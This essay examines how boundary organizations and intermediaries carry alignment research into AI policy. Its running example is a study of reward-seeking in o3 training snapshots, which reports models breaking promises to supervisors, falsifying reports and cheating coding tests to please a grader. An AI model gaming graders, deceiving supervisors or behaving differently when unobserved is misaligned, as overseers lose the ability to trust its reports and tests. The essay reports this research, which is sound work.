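# What makes boundary organizations effective at carrying alignment research into policy

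## Alignment findings and their route to government

Alignment research studies whether AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to make them do so. Its results bear on government decisions, such as whether a company must test a model before releasing it and what the company must disclose afterwards. Few ministers or legislators read the papers, so they generally learn about the findings through intermediaries. Some intermediaries are boundary organizations, which involve people from both science and politics and answer to both. Such organizations have existed for decades in air pollution, ozone and climate research, but they are recent in AI. Governments commissioned the first international report on AI safety in 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England.

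### What alignment researchers study, and where

Developers choose a measurable objective for a modern AI model, rather than writing out its rules, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model until it scores well. The objective often captures only part of what the developers intend, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Researchers cannot yet reliably train systems to behave as intended, or explain why a system produces a particular output. Alignment researchers study when models depart from what developers intend, and how to detect and correct these departures.

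Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats alignment as the technical core of AI safety, a wider field that also includes company procedures and governance standards. Navaie notes that most AI researchers show what a system can do, whereas alignment researchers often have to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure. For that purpose, the 0.1% of cases a system fails are more informative than its test score of 99.9%.

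Researchers use the word "alignment" differently and disagree about what it should mean. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found two largely separate literatures, one on deceptive behaviour and catastrophic risk, the other on social bias and present harms. An official who consults two experts on alignment may therefore hear about two different problems.

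Several kinds of institution do alignment research. The organizations in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which collected the safety literature, include companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta), university centres such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and nonprofits such as Redwood Research. They also include a government body, the UK AI Security Institute, and METR, an evaluator (an organization outside the developers that tests AI systems or investigates their behaviour). Companies have most of the resources. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory alone as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic research on AI, US$1.5 billion.

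### An example: the reward-seeking study

The example throughout is a recent finding about reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure strengthens whatever scored well. A model can score highly because it pursues what its developers intended or because it has learned to track what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both kinds of model produce the same outputs, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them.

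The second disposition is reward-seeking. A team from OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research set out to measure it and to see whether it grows during training. They published the work in July 2026 as a blog post by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, and a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The worry is that a model that behaves well because a grader rewards it may behave differently when no grader is present. Such a model may also pass safety tests, because those have graders too.

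A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals a disposition to do what its grader rewards. In one case, a version of OpenAI's o3 model was asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data nearby indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model inferred the grader's preference in its reasoning and returned 4. But a model can also act on information about its grader without writing anything down. Researchers cannot reliably test for this disposition by stating a grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognize the test.

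Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model had absorbed in training. They generated thousands of articles, memos and textbook passages describing a fictional world, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions of it. In one version the grader rewards a certain style of code and users prefer the alternative. In the other the preferences are the reverse. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never show an AI system acting on it. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary tasks and counted how often the style appeared. If *f* is the style, the measure is

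rate of *f* when the grader rewards *f* and users oppose it − rate of *f* when users prefer *f* and the grader opposes it.

A model indifferent to both parties scores zero, and a positive gap means it sides with the grader. The two parties must want opposite things. When preliminary experiments described one party's preference at a time, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, and the measurement could not separate them.

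The team applied the method to four snapshots of o3 taken during a training run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late snapshots, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

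The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that demands finishing the task. The table shows the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

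| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Telling the late snapshot that the grader rewards finished tasks had little effect on the 87% rate, because the snapshot broke the promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents. The opposite belief, that the grader rewards honesty, lowered the rate to 9%. The finding is the gap between these two rates and its growth during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

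To check that the method measures what it should, the team tried it on models with a known disposition. Redwood Research had trained two models to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in one, compared with 33 in the unmodified original, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2. The team had also trained three models, each to please a particular party. These mostly gave the expected answer, but the one trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

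The findings have considerable limits, which the paper states openly. The evidence on growth comes from one training run of one family of models. The tasks were mostly short programming exercises rather than the long projects where a failure would matter most. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed. Training on the documents may have changed the models in ways nobody checked, and a future model might detect the implanted beliefs and suppress its response. Most importantly, the snapshots had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI sold to the public.

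### Why such a finding stalls

An official who wants to use this result has to understand why there are two copies of the model and why the 87% figure alone is not the finding. The usual signs of quality, such as peer review and independent checks, are little help. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that none of the research it cites on alignment safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves so quickly. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. With ten papers and a single coder, the true rate could be as high as 28%, but the practice is evidently uncommon. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations, which is to the field's credit, but officials still lack an independent assessment.

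Another difficulty is that studies can lag behind the latest models. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, but the study did not appear until July 2026, when METR had already tested a much later model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This does not show that they seek reward less, because a reward-seeking model would also stop cheating once its grader penalized it. A legislator who brought the July paper to a December hearing would first have to explain that distinction.

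Bengio and colleagues observe that AI capabilities improve from month to month while major legislation takes years. Their example is rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computation when the model is running, which such a threshold does not count. Change was too fast even for a yearly report, so the leaders of the *International AI Safety Report* issued an update between its first two editions, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

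AI companies also hold much of the evidence. Apollo could study the o3 snapshots because OpenAI chose to collaborate. An outside laboratory could repeat the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, but would need OpenAI's permission to repeat the central result. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven advantages that AI companies have over people seeking evidence from them. Access to the model is only one of these; others include access to training data, internal documents and records of how the system behaves in use. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since information disclosed to a regulator can leak to competitors. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that other high-stakes industries let regulators verify confidential information without publishing it, so governments could reduce this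 obstacle.

Finally, the finding does not determine what governments should do. Højmark and colleagues end by urging AI companies to audit their models for reward-seeking throughout training, and researchers to build better methods, but they recommend nothing to governments. A government could require such audits, pay for a replication, demand that companies publish their results, or wait for evidence from a second training run. A gap of 78 points does not settle the choice, which depends on costs and on how much risk the public should bear. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives the same warning in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026.

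### Who carries the evidence

Research reaches officials through open channels, but someone has to submit it. US agencies invite written comments on proposed rules, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 of these comments on AI matters. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Of all citations to research, 41.9% were to preprints, which had not yet passed peer review.

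These figures cover AI policy in general and measure only what people supplied, not whether government used it. Tran and colleagues cite Love, who analyzed 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may acknowledge evidence mainly to protect its rule in court.

Comments are an occasional route. The more regular work falls to five main kinds of intermediary:

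- Government AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, study and test AI models from within the state.
- International panels, such as the UN panel and the experts behind the *International AI Safety Report*, review existing research for many governments at once.
- Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models and report on what they find.
- Think tanks, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, turn research into analysis and proposals for policy.
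- Industry bodies, such as trade associations, bring their member companies' evidence and positions to officials.

These intermediaries differ in who pays them, who appoints their experts, what they can see inside companies and whether they recommend policies. Any of them could bring the reward-seeking study to a minister. Scholars of older fields have argued that officials use such information when they find it credible, relevant to a decision they face, and produced by a legitimate process. Which features of an intermediary lead officials to see its information this way, and so to use it?

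## What counts as a boundary organization

The political scientist David Guston argued around 2000 that research reaches policy more easily through what he called boundary organizations. Many writers now use the term for almost any office between science and government, but the original definition is narrow, and few of the bodies that carry alignment research fully meet it. The definition builds on two earlier ideas from the sociology of science, boundary work and boundary objects.

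### Boundary work

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists distinguish science from non-science in practice, rather than looking for the feature that separates the two, as philosophers had long done. In what Gieryn called boundary work, scientists attribute selected qualities to science in order to exclude some other activity. By doing so they gain authority and resources, deny both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protect their research from political interference.

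Gieryn's example is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian London. His competitors were the clergy and engineers. The clergy claimed authority over natural events, and the government still called national days of prayer against cholera and cattle plague. Engineers, many of them self-taught, had built the railways and telegraphs without much help from scientists. Tyndall stressed that science was practical and rested on observation when he contrasted it with religion, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering.

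Boundary work, or drawing the line between science and non-science, is easy in alignment because researchers publish much of their work as blog posts and preprints. An adviser who tells a minister that the reward-seeking study is "just a blog post" is doing boundary work, and so is a company that presents its own blog posts as science.

The line between science and policy also matters inside government. Sheila Jasanoff studied the committees of scientists that advise US regulatory agencies. *Between Politics and Science* (Guston, 2000) recounts her finding that policymaking became harder when scientists and officials insisted on separating science cleanly from policy, and easier when they deliberately blurred the two. But the right amount of blurring differed from case to case, and she gave no rule for finding it.

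### Boundary objects and standardized packages

People can cooperate across such a line without agreeing on where it lies. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, founded in 1908. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution and the environment. To get it, he needed amateur collectors, paid field hands, university administrators and the museum's founder and wealthy patron, the amateur naturalist Annie Alexander, all of whom had aims different from his.

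Star and Griesemer credit the museum's success partly to boundary objects. These are things that several groups use for their own purposes, flexible enough to suit each group but "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites." They distinguish four types:

- Repositories are ordered collections, such as the museum's specimens, from which each group takes what it needs.
- Ideal types are simplified descriptions, such as the concept of a species, that fit no single case exactly.
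- Coincident boundaries are shared outlines with different contents, such as a map of California on which collectors mark campsites and ecologists mark life zones.
- Standardized forms are common ways of recording information, such as the sheet a collector fills in for each animal.

Grinnell also prescribed exactly how collectors should preserve and describe what they caught. The sociologist Joan Fujimura later called a combination of boundary objects and common methods a "standardized package". A package is more restrictive than a boundary object alone and can change how people work on both sides. In Guston's example, staff at the US National Institutes of Health at first negotiated each research agreement with a private company separately. They later wrote a model agreement, which made such collaborations easier for scientists and firms.

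Boundary objects and standardized packages work only as long as both sides choose to use them. For example, if politicians stop accepting patents as a measure of useful research, patents no longer connect them to the laboratory. Guston wanted a connection that would last even without goodwill between the two sides.

### Guston's three criteria

Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, give three criteria for a boundary organization:

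1. It provides the opportunity, and sometimes the incentives, for people to create and use boundary objects and standardized packages.
2. It involves actors from both sides of the boundary, as well as professionals who often mediate between them.
3. It exists at the frontier between politics and science, with "distinct lines of accountability to each."

Agricultural extension in the United States illustrates the third criterion. A county educator brings research from a state agricultural college to local farmers and takes their questions back. The college employs the educator, but an elected county committee helps set the educator's priorities and can recommend hiring or firing. David Cash used more than 80 interviews and a survey of 220 extension agents to study this system on the High Plains, where farmers were depleting an aquifer. Educators helped farmers and scientists work together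 to build models of crops and groundwater. The farmers supplied realistic inputs and the scientists supplied technical knowledge, and neither group alone could have made a model that was both useful and scientifically sound.

Guston also applied the criterion more loosely to the International Research Institute for Climate Prediction, which makes seasonal forecasts. He counted the scientific community as a principal because its members judge the forecasts, influence funding and decide whether to collaborate, though nobody in that community can dismiss the director. On the strict reading, each side must control something the organization cannot do without, such as its budget or appointments, whereas a good reputation among scientists is enough on the loose one. Nearly every research organization wants a good reputation, so the loose reading excludes very little.

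### Why answer to two principals?

The third criterion comes from principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. A principal who cannot do a task delegates it to an agent who knows more about the work. Guston traces the difficulty of such delegation in science policy back to 1884, when the geologist John Wesley Powell told a congressional commission that the law could not directly control research because research changed constantly as it went along.

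The principal has two problems. The first is hidden information, which means that before the work begins, the principal cannot tell which agent is competent and shares its goals. A health insurer has this problem when the people keenest to buy insurance are those who expect to be ill. The second is hidden behaviour, which means that once the work begins, the principal cannot see whether the agent is doing it properly. A fire insurer has this problem when a policyholder is tempted to burn down the building. Insurers respond with monitoring, such as medical examinations and fire investigations, and with incentives, such as lower premiums for non-smokers.

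A government that wants to know whether an AI model seeks reward may choose a laboratory that lacks the skill to find out or has a stake in the answer. It may then be unable to tell if the laboratory ran weak tests or left out an awkward result. Researchers, in turn, must show people who cannot judge the work for themselves that it is honest and useful.

For decades after the Second World War, the US government largely trusted scientists. Congress began to lose that trust in the late 1970s. *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, Guston's essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, describes two offices that took the place of that trust. The Office of Research Integrity monitors how universities handle allegations of misconduct. The Office of Technology Transfer at the National Institutes of Health gives researchers an incentive by helping them patent inventions and earn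 royalties. Both offices serve scientists as well as politicians. Monitoring, for example, reassures Congress and protects researchers from direct political meddling.

A single principal could monitor and reward an agent, but Guston argues that adding a second makes the organization depend on both sides for its resources, so it risks losing one if it favours the other. Its staff therefore have a reason to settle disagreements internally and to produce something both sides can use. They may renegotiate the line between science and politics every day, but outsiders see a stable arrangement. Guston compares this to James Madison's idea of making opposing interests check each other. The workshop report's example is the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which answered to both Democrats and Republicans. It fits the logic of two principals well, but the division was between parties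 rather than between science and politics.

The argument has several weak points. Arie Rip, who studied research councils, concluded that having two patrons leaves a council relatively independent of either, so a second principal may loosen control instead of tightening it. One principal may also dominate the other. William Clark, who directed the Harvard project behind the workshop, recommended outside reviews to check whether either side had "stolen the agenda."

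The more serious problem is that an organization can please both its principals and still be wrong. A government that wants investment and an AI company that wants sales might both welcome a reassuring test result. Charles Powers is a founder of the Health Effects Institute, which the US government and the car industry fund jointly. He argued at the workshop that a boundary organization must put competent truth-seeking above its own survival, which the three criteria do not guarantee.

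Guston and colleagues describe the workshop's five case studies as a "plausibility probe", not a formal test. The cases show that boundary organizations exist and can be useful, but they do not isolate the effect of having a second principal.

### Bodies that resemble boundary organizations

Boundary organizations are most easily confused with boundary-spanning organizations, an older term from the sociology of organizations. The older term describes how an organization deals with its surroundings to obtain resources, respond to threats and insulate itself from outside authority. The boundary it refers to separates the organization's members from outsiders. A boundary organization, by contrast, gains its stability by submitting to outside authorities. The distinction has since faded. Pew Charitable Trusts (2016) uses "boundary-spanners" for individuals, programs or organizations that help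 to fit research to its use. Bernstein and Compagnon (2017), in *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, note that scholars of international relations now commonly apply Guston's term to organizations between science and policy, and ask how useful it is there.

A think tank may employ both scientists and former officials, but it normally answers to its own board and funders. It still does plenty of boundary work. *Credibility in Policy Expertise*, an analysis of 12 policy research settings, found that policy experts gain credibility by choosing how far to distance themselves from academic research. For example, they contrast their quick, responsive analysis with slow, rigorous scholarship, or their easily understood work with the complexity of specialist research.

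Advocacy groups seek a particular decision, and their supporters judge them by whether they get it. They can still connect science and politics. The sociologist Kelly Moore studied American public interest organizations that let scientists act as advocates while keeping their standing as scientists. Moore treated these organizations as boundary objects, which is a weaker claim than calling them boundary organizations, because a boundary object need not be accountable to politicians.

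An epistemic community, in the sense the political scientist Peter Haas popularized in the 1990s, is a network of experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what policy should achieve. Many alignment researchers arguably form one. But a network has no budget or director, so nobody can hold it to account as a body. A regulator, by contrast, has a definite structure, can legally issue binding decisions, and answers to legislatures and courts. It may employ many scientists without giving the scientific community any formal say.

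### Are there only two sides?

At the workshop, Clark Miller objected that the definition assumes science and politics are two fairly uniform domains, although institutions within each differ greatly. Miller's example was the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, which the 1992 UN climate convention created. Its members are government representatives with relevant expertise, but they behaved like a legislative subcommittee. They requested advice from others, judged it and passed their conclusions to the governments that had signed the convention. They rarely gave expert advice themselves.

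Miller called this work hybrid management, because most of the questions mixed facts and values. Counting a country's greenhouse gas emissions, for instance, requires a choice of what to count as well as a method for counting it. Miller identified several tasks:

- Hybridization combines technical and political judgements into a usable standard, such as a method for emissions inventories.
- Deconstruction exposes the assumptions in a scientific claim. The body worked by consensus, so even a small country could insist that others hear its doubts.
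- Demarcation assigns each question to a scientific institution, a political one or a mixed one, and revises the assignment as events change.
- Warranting credibility means finding procedures that make information believable in countries with different standards of proof.

On this view, analysts should ask who performs each task instead of looking for one organization between scientists and politicians. Miller also thought Guston's account made intermediaries look too weak, since a body that assigns questions to others has considerable power over both groups.

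Guston describes the boundary as shifting and ambiguous and treats renegotiating it as the organization's daily work, so the criticism that his account is static is only partly fair. A bigger problem is that the account leaves out other boundaries, several of which appear in the workshop's own cases. Agricultural extension connects counties, states and the federal government, and the climate institute connects rich countries with poor ones. In AI, the obvious omission is the developer, which produces research and may face regulation because of it, so it belongs neither to an independent scientific community nor to government.

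Ten years later, a group that included Guston in effect replied with *Toward a General Theory of Boundary Work* (Clark, Tomich et al., 2010), a study of an agricultural research programme with sites across the humid tropics, from the Amazon to Sumatra. They found six kinds of boundary work, which differ in whether the knowledge comes from one source or several and in whether people use it for general understanding, for a decision by one person such as a farmer or minister, or for a negotiation between parties in conflict. For general understanding, users must find the knowledge credible. A decision-maker must also find it relevant, and parties to a negotiation must also find the process legitimate.

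The hardest kind involves several sources and several users. In Sumberjaya, an upland region of Sumatra, small farmers had converted rainforest to coffee. Officials feared for the water supply downstream, and in the early 1990s police evicted farmers from land the state classified as protected forest. Neither side trusted the other. Programme staff met each group separately, took its knowledge seriously and then brought the groups together. Their research showed that coffee farms with mixed trees could give farmers an income while providing the conservation the government wanted. This led to a system of community forestry permits, which Clark and colleagues treat as a boundary object because farmers and officials could each use it for their own ends.

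This case supports Guston's first two criteria but casts doubt on the third. The researchers found almost no formal accountability in such highly politicized settings, because no institution existed that all sides would accept as a guarantor. The work succeeded through the programme's commitment and the reputations of a few individuals. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this may not survive a change of staff. The study covers only one programme, and two of its authors worked for the centre that ran the Indonesian project. Still, it shows that an intermediary can be effective without two formal principals, at least for a while.

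The scheme implies that the same alignment finding may need to be handled differently for different audiences. A minister deciding whether to fund an audit of reward-seeking needs a credible and relevant account of the study. Governments negotiating a joint testing standard would also want to know who chose the questions and whether all the evidence came from one country's companies.

### Five AI bodies against the criteria

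The table applies the criteria to five bodies, with the third on its strict reading.

| Body | Creates shared objects or packages? | Involves both sides and mediators? | Who can hold it to account? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, including free software for testing models | Yes, researchers and civil servants work together | Ministers formally, researchers only informally | Boundary organization on the loose reading only |
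| METR | Yes, notably the time horizon | Partly, since officials have no formal role | Its board and donors | Independent evaluator |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, mainly for its members | Partly, since companies predominate | Its member companies | Industry body |
| A company's policy team | Sometimes, such as reports on a model's tests | Partly, since it meets officials as outsiders | Its employer | Boundary-spanning unit |
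| A philanthropically funded think tank | Sometimes | Often, through its staff and advisers | Its board and donors | Think tank |

The UK institute is the hardest to classify. Belonging to a government department does not rule it out, since Guston's first examples were also government offices. Scientists can refuse to work there or criticize its publications, and it would struggle without their respect. But no scientific body appoints its leaders or controls part of its budget. If ministers told it to stop studying alignment, researchers could only protest or resign.

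METR fails the strict test because it is more independent of government. Officials can read its investigations of AI incidents, but they cannot set its agenda. METR does often need companies' cooperation. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist increased METR's confidence in the results of its GPT-5 evaluation. A company that can withhold such answers has some power over an evaluator, even if it pays the evaluator nothing.

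The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, mainly crosses the boundary between competing companies. A company's policy team fits the older idea of boundary-spanning almost exactly, since part of its job is to protect the company from unwelcome regulation. Its staff may describe an alignment finding accurately, and may know it better than anyone else present, but officials cannot penalize them for leaving something out.

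None of the five passes the strict test, so their usefulness to both sides depends more on reputation and goodwill than on the mutual control Guston had in mind. They can still be effective, as the Sumatran case shows.

### METR's time horizon

The clearest boundary object in AI is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, largely in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fitted a curve of the following form:

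probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months (about tenfold a year), and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

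Researchers use the measure to compare models and to forecast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking humans 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

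The chart appeals to officials because it uses a familiar unit and shows a rate of change. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip points out that it is a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. Officials can compare the doubling time with the legislative calendar without having an opinion about *β*. If a law takes two years to pass and the trend continues, the models it governs will have a horizon about a hundred times longer than those its drafters knew.

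This fits Star and Griesemer's description well, because the number has a loose meaning in common use and a precise one in the laboratory. But the loose meaning can mislead. A 27-hour horizon means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task of that length, not that it can do so reliably or work unattended for 27 hours. If *β* were 1, the same model would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 7 hours, and 99% on tasks of about 16 minutes. A minister considering AI for a public service would care more about those figures than about the 27-hour horizon.

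The tasks matter too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's latest tests, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test with a checkable answer, so this doesn't refute METR's measurements, but it counts against reading them as forecasts of what AI can do in an office. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizon, which would help specialists more than ministers.

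The time horizon also measures capability, not alignment. A model with a long horizon may or may not do what its developers intend. Alignment researchers have no measure of alignment that officials can use as easily as the time horizon.

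## Credibility, relevance and legitimacy as joint conditions

A convenient measure such as METR's time horizon helps an intermediary explain a finding, but officials may still ignore it. David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, a group centred at Harvard, argued in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) that people act on technical information only if they find it credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. Other writers have since applied this explanation to volcano warnings, satellite data and the committees of the World Health Organization.

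Until then, the organizers of scientific assessments (expert reviews of existing knowledge for decision-makers) had worried mainly about credibility. The founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change relied on peer review and careful vetting, but participants from developing countries soon objected that few of their own scientists took part. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed because the governments it addressed had little interest in the questions its authors chose.

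### Three judgements by an audience

Cash and colleagues introduce relevance, credibility and legitimacy by adding people to a simple situation. At first, one scientist advises one decision-maker, and must learn which questions the decision-maker faces, or the advice will be irrelevant. A second scientist then gives conflicting advice, so the decision-maker has to judge which scientist is more credible. Finally, a second decision-maker with different interests joins. Both now care about who framed the problem and whose concerns the scientists considered, and either may reject a sound and useful answer because the process seems unfair.

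- Credibility is an audience's judgement that information is technically sound and its source trustworthy. Few officials can check the science themselves, so they go by the process, the names of the experts and the organization's record.
- Relevance, which Cash and colleagues call salience, is an audience's judgement that information bears on a decision it faces and comes in time for that decision. Farmers need to know when the rains will start as well as how much rain will fall.
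- Legitimacy is an audience's judgement that the process behind the information was fair and took its concerns into account. Audiences look at who took part, who chose them, and how they produced and checked the results.

Credibility, relevance and legitimacy are judgements, so different audiences can judge the same report differently. Cash and colleagues imagine a state geological survey's study of an aquifer. State officials trust it because the survey has the best geologists in the state and submits its work to peer review. Local landowners distrust it because the geologists don't know the conditions on their land. Judgements also spread between audiences, since people more readily find information credible when others already do.

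Credibility is therefore different from accuracy. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* uses the same framework but lists "quality" in place of credibility, which obscures the difference. A health ministry can distrust a committee's excellent advice and trust a poor report from a famous institute. Credibility follows accuracy more closely when an audience can compare predictions with events. Farmers can check a rainfall forecast every season, but officials have few chances to check a warning about how a future AI model will behave when nobody is evaluating it.

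### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. An audience uses information only if its credibility, relevance and legitimacy each reach that audience's threshold, the level below which it ignores or resists the information.
2. Thresholds differ between audiences and issues, and change over time.
3. An attempt to raise one attribute can lower or raise the others.
4. Organizations that deliberately manage the boundary between researchers and decision-makers keep all three attributes above their thresholds more often than those that do not.

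If the premises are right, an intermediary should find out whether credibility, relevance or legitimacy is closest to failing with the audience it needs, rather than keep improving the science.

The claim that thresholds exist rests on cases such as the biodiversity assessment, in which an audience ignored information that was weak in one respect. Cash and colleagues did not try to say where the thresholds lie. This makes the claim hard to refute, because anyone can say afterwards that a neglected report must have fallen below one. The group's 2003 article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, has a milder version, in which efforts are "more likely to be effective" when they enhance all three attributes together. A single report that officials used despite thinking it unfair would refute the "only if" of 2002, but refuting the milder version would require comparing how often officials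 use reports that are strong in all three attributes with how often they use other reports.

Such exceptions probably exist. Cash and colleagues note that people who dislike an assessment's implications stress its uncertainties to attack its credibility. People who like the implications presumably lower their standards. A minister may find the reward-seeking study credible because they already want to regulate AI companies, in which case its credibility did not lead to the decision.

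The thresholds for credibility, relevance and legitimacy plausibly vary. For example, the organizers of the US National Assessment of climate change first assembled regional groups of interested people to choose the questions, which helped relevance and legitimacy. They then gave the analysis to a narrower group of experts, which helped credibility.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an intermediary publishes a report on the reward-seeking study for three audiences. The table uses invented numbers to show how each audience scores the report from 0 to 10 on each attribute, with that audience's threshold in brackets.

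| Audience | Credibility | Relevance | Legitimacy | Average | Verdict by thresholds | Verdict by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister deciding whether to fund audits | 7 (6) | 8 (7) | 6 (3) | 7.0 (5.3) | Uses it | Uses it |
| Legislative committee examining the newest models | 8 (5) | 3 (6) | 8 (4) | 6.3 (5.0) | Ignores it | Uses it |
| Foreign government negotiating a testing standard | 8 (6) | 9 (5) | 4 (7) | 7.0 (6.0) | Ignores it | Uses it |

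The committee considers a study of o3 too old for its purpose. The foreign government objects that nobody from its country helped to choose the questions. If *C*, *R* and *L* are an audience's scores and *c*, *r* and *l* its thresholds, the two rules for using the report are:

threshold rule: the smallest of (*C* − *c*), (*R* − *r*) and (*L* − *l*) is at least 0

average rule: (*C* − *c*) + (*R* − *r*) + (*L* − *l*) is at least 0

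Under the average rule, all three audiences use the report. The committee's high score for legitimacy offsets its low score for relevance, and the reverse is true for the foreign government. Under the threshold rule, a high score cannot offset a failing one, so only the minister uses the report.

The best next step also depends on which rule is used. Suppose a second laboratory replicates the study and credibility rises by two points with everyone. Every average improves, but no result changes under the threshold rule, because credibility was never the obstacle. Suppose instead that the intermediary invites experts from the foreign government's country to review the report. Legitimacy with that government rises from 4 to 7, just meeting the threshold. But the review takes six months, the minister makes the budget decision in the meantime, and relevance for the minister falls from 8 to 6,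 which is too low. The intermediary might have satisfied both audiences by sending the minister a short note first and holding the joint review afterwards.

Real thresholds are probably less sharp than these. A committee with no other evidence might accept a report it would normally reject. Each attribute might instead raise the chance that a report is used, with strength in one partly offsetting weakness in another. This rule would fit the 2003 wording and most of the published cases equally well. To tell the rules apart, researchers would need reports that scored very low on one attribute and very high on the other two. Cash and colleagues cite several such reports that failed but do not describe a search for any that succeeded.

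### When one attribute costs another

Cash and colleagues list ways in which the attributes work against each other and ways in which they help each other:

| Attempt to raise | How it can backfire | How it can help the others |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Isolating scientists removes decision-makers' questions (relevance) and limits who takes part (legitimacy) | Experts from other disciplines or excluded groups ask new questions (relevance) and widen participation (legitimacy) |
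| Relevance | Involving decision-makers makes the science look political (credibility) or brings in people whom others do not accept (legitimacy) | Users contribute local knowledge (credibility) and more of them have a say (legitimacy) |
| Legitimacy | New participants change the question (relevance) or make the science look political (credibility) | New participants contribute other kinds of knowledge (credibility) and bring users closer to the research (relevance) |

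Almost any step can help or hurt, so the table lists things to watch for and doesn't predict what will happen. Cash and colleagues admit they had found no formula for balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy.

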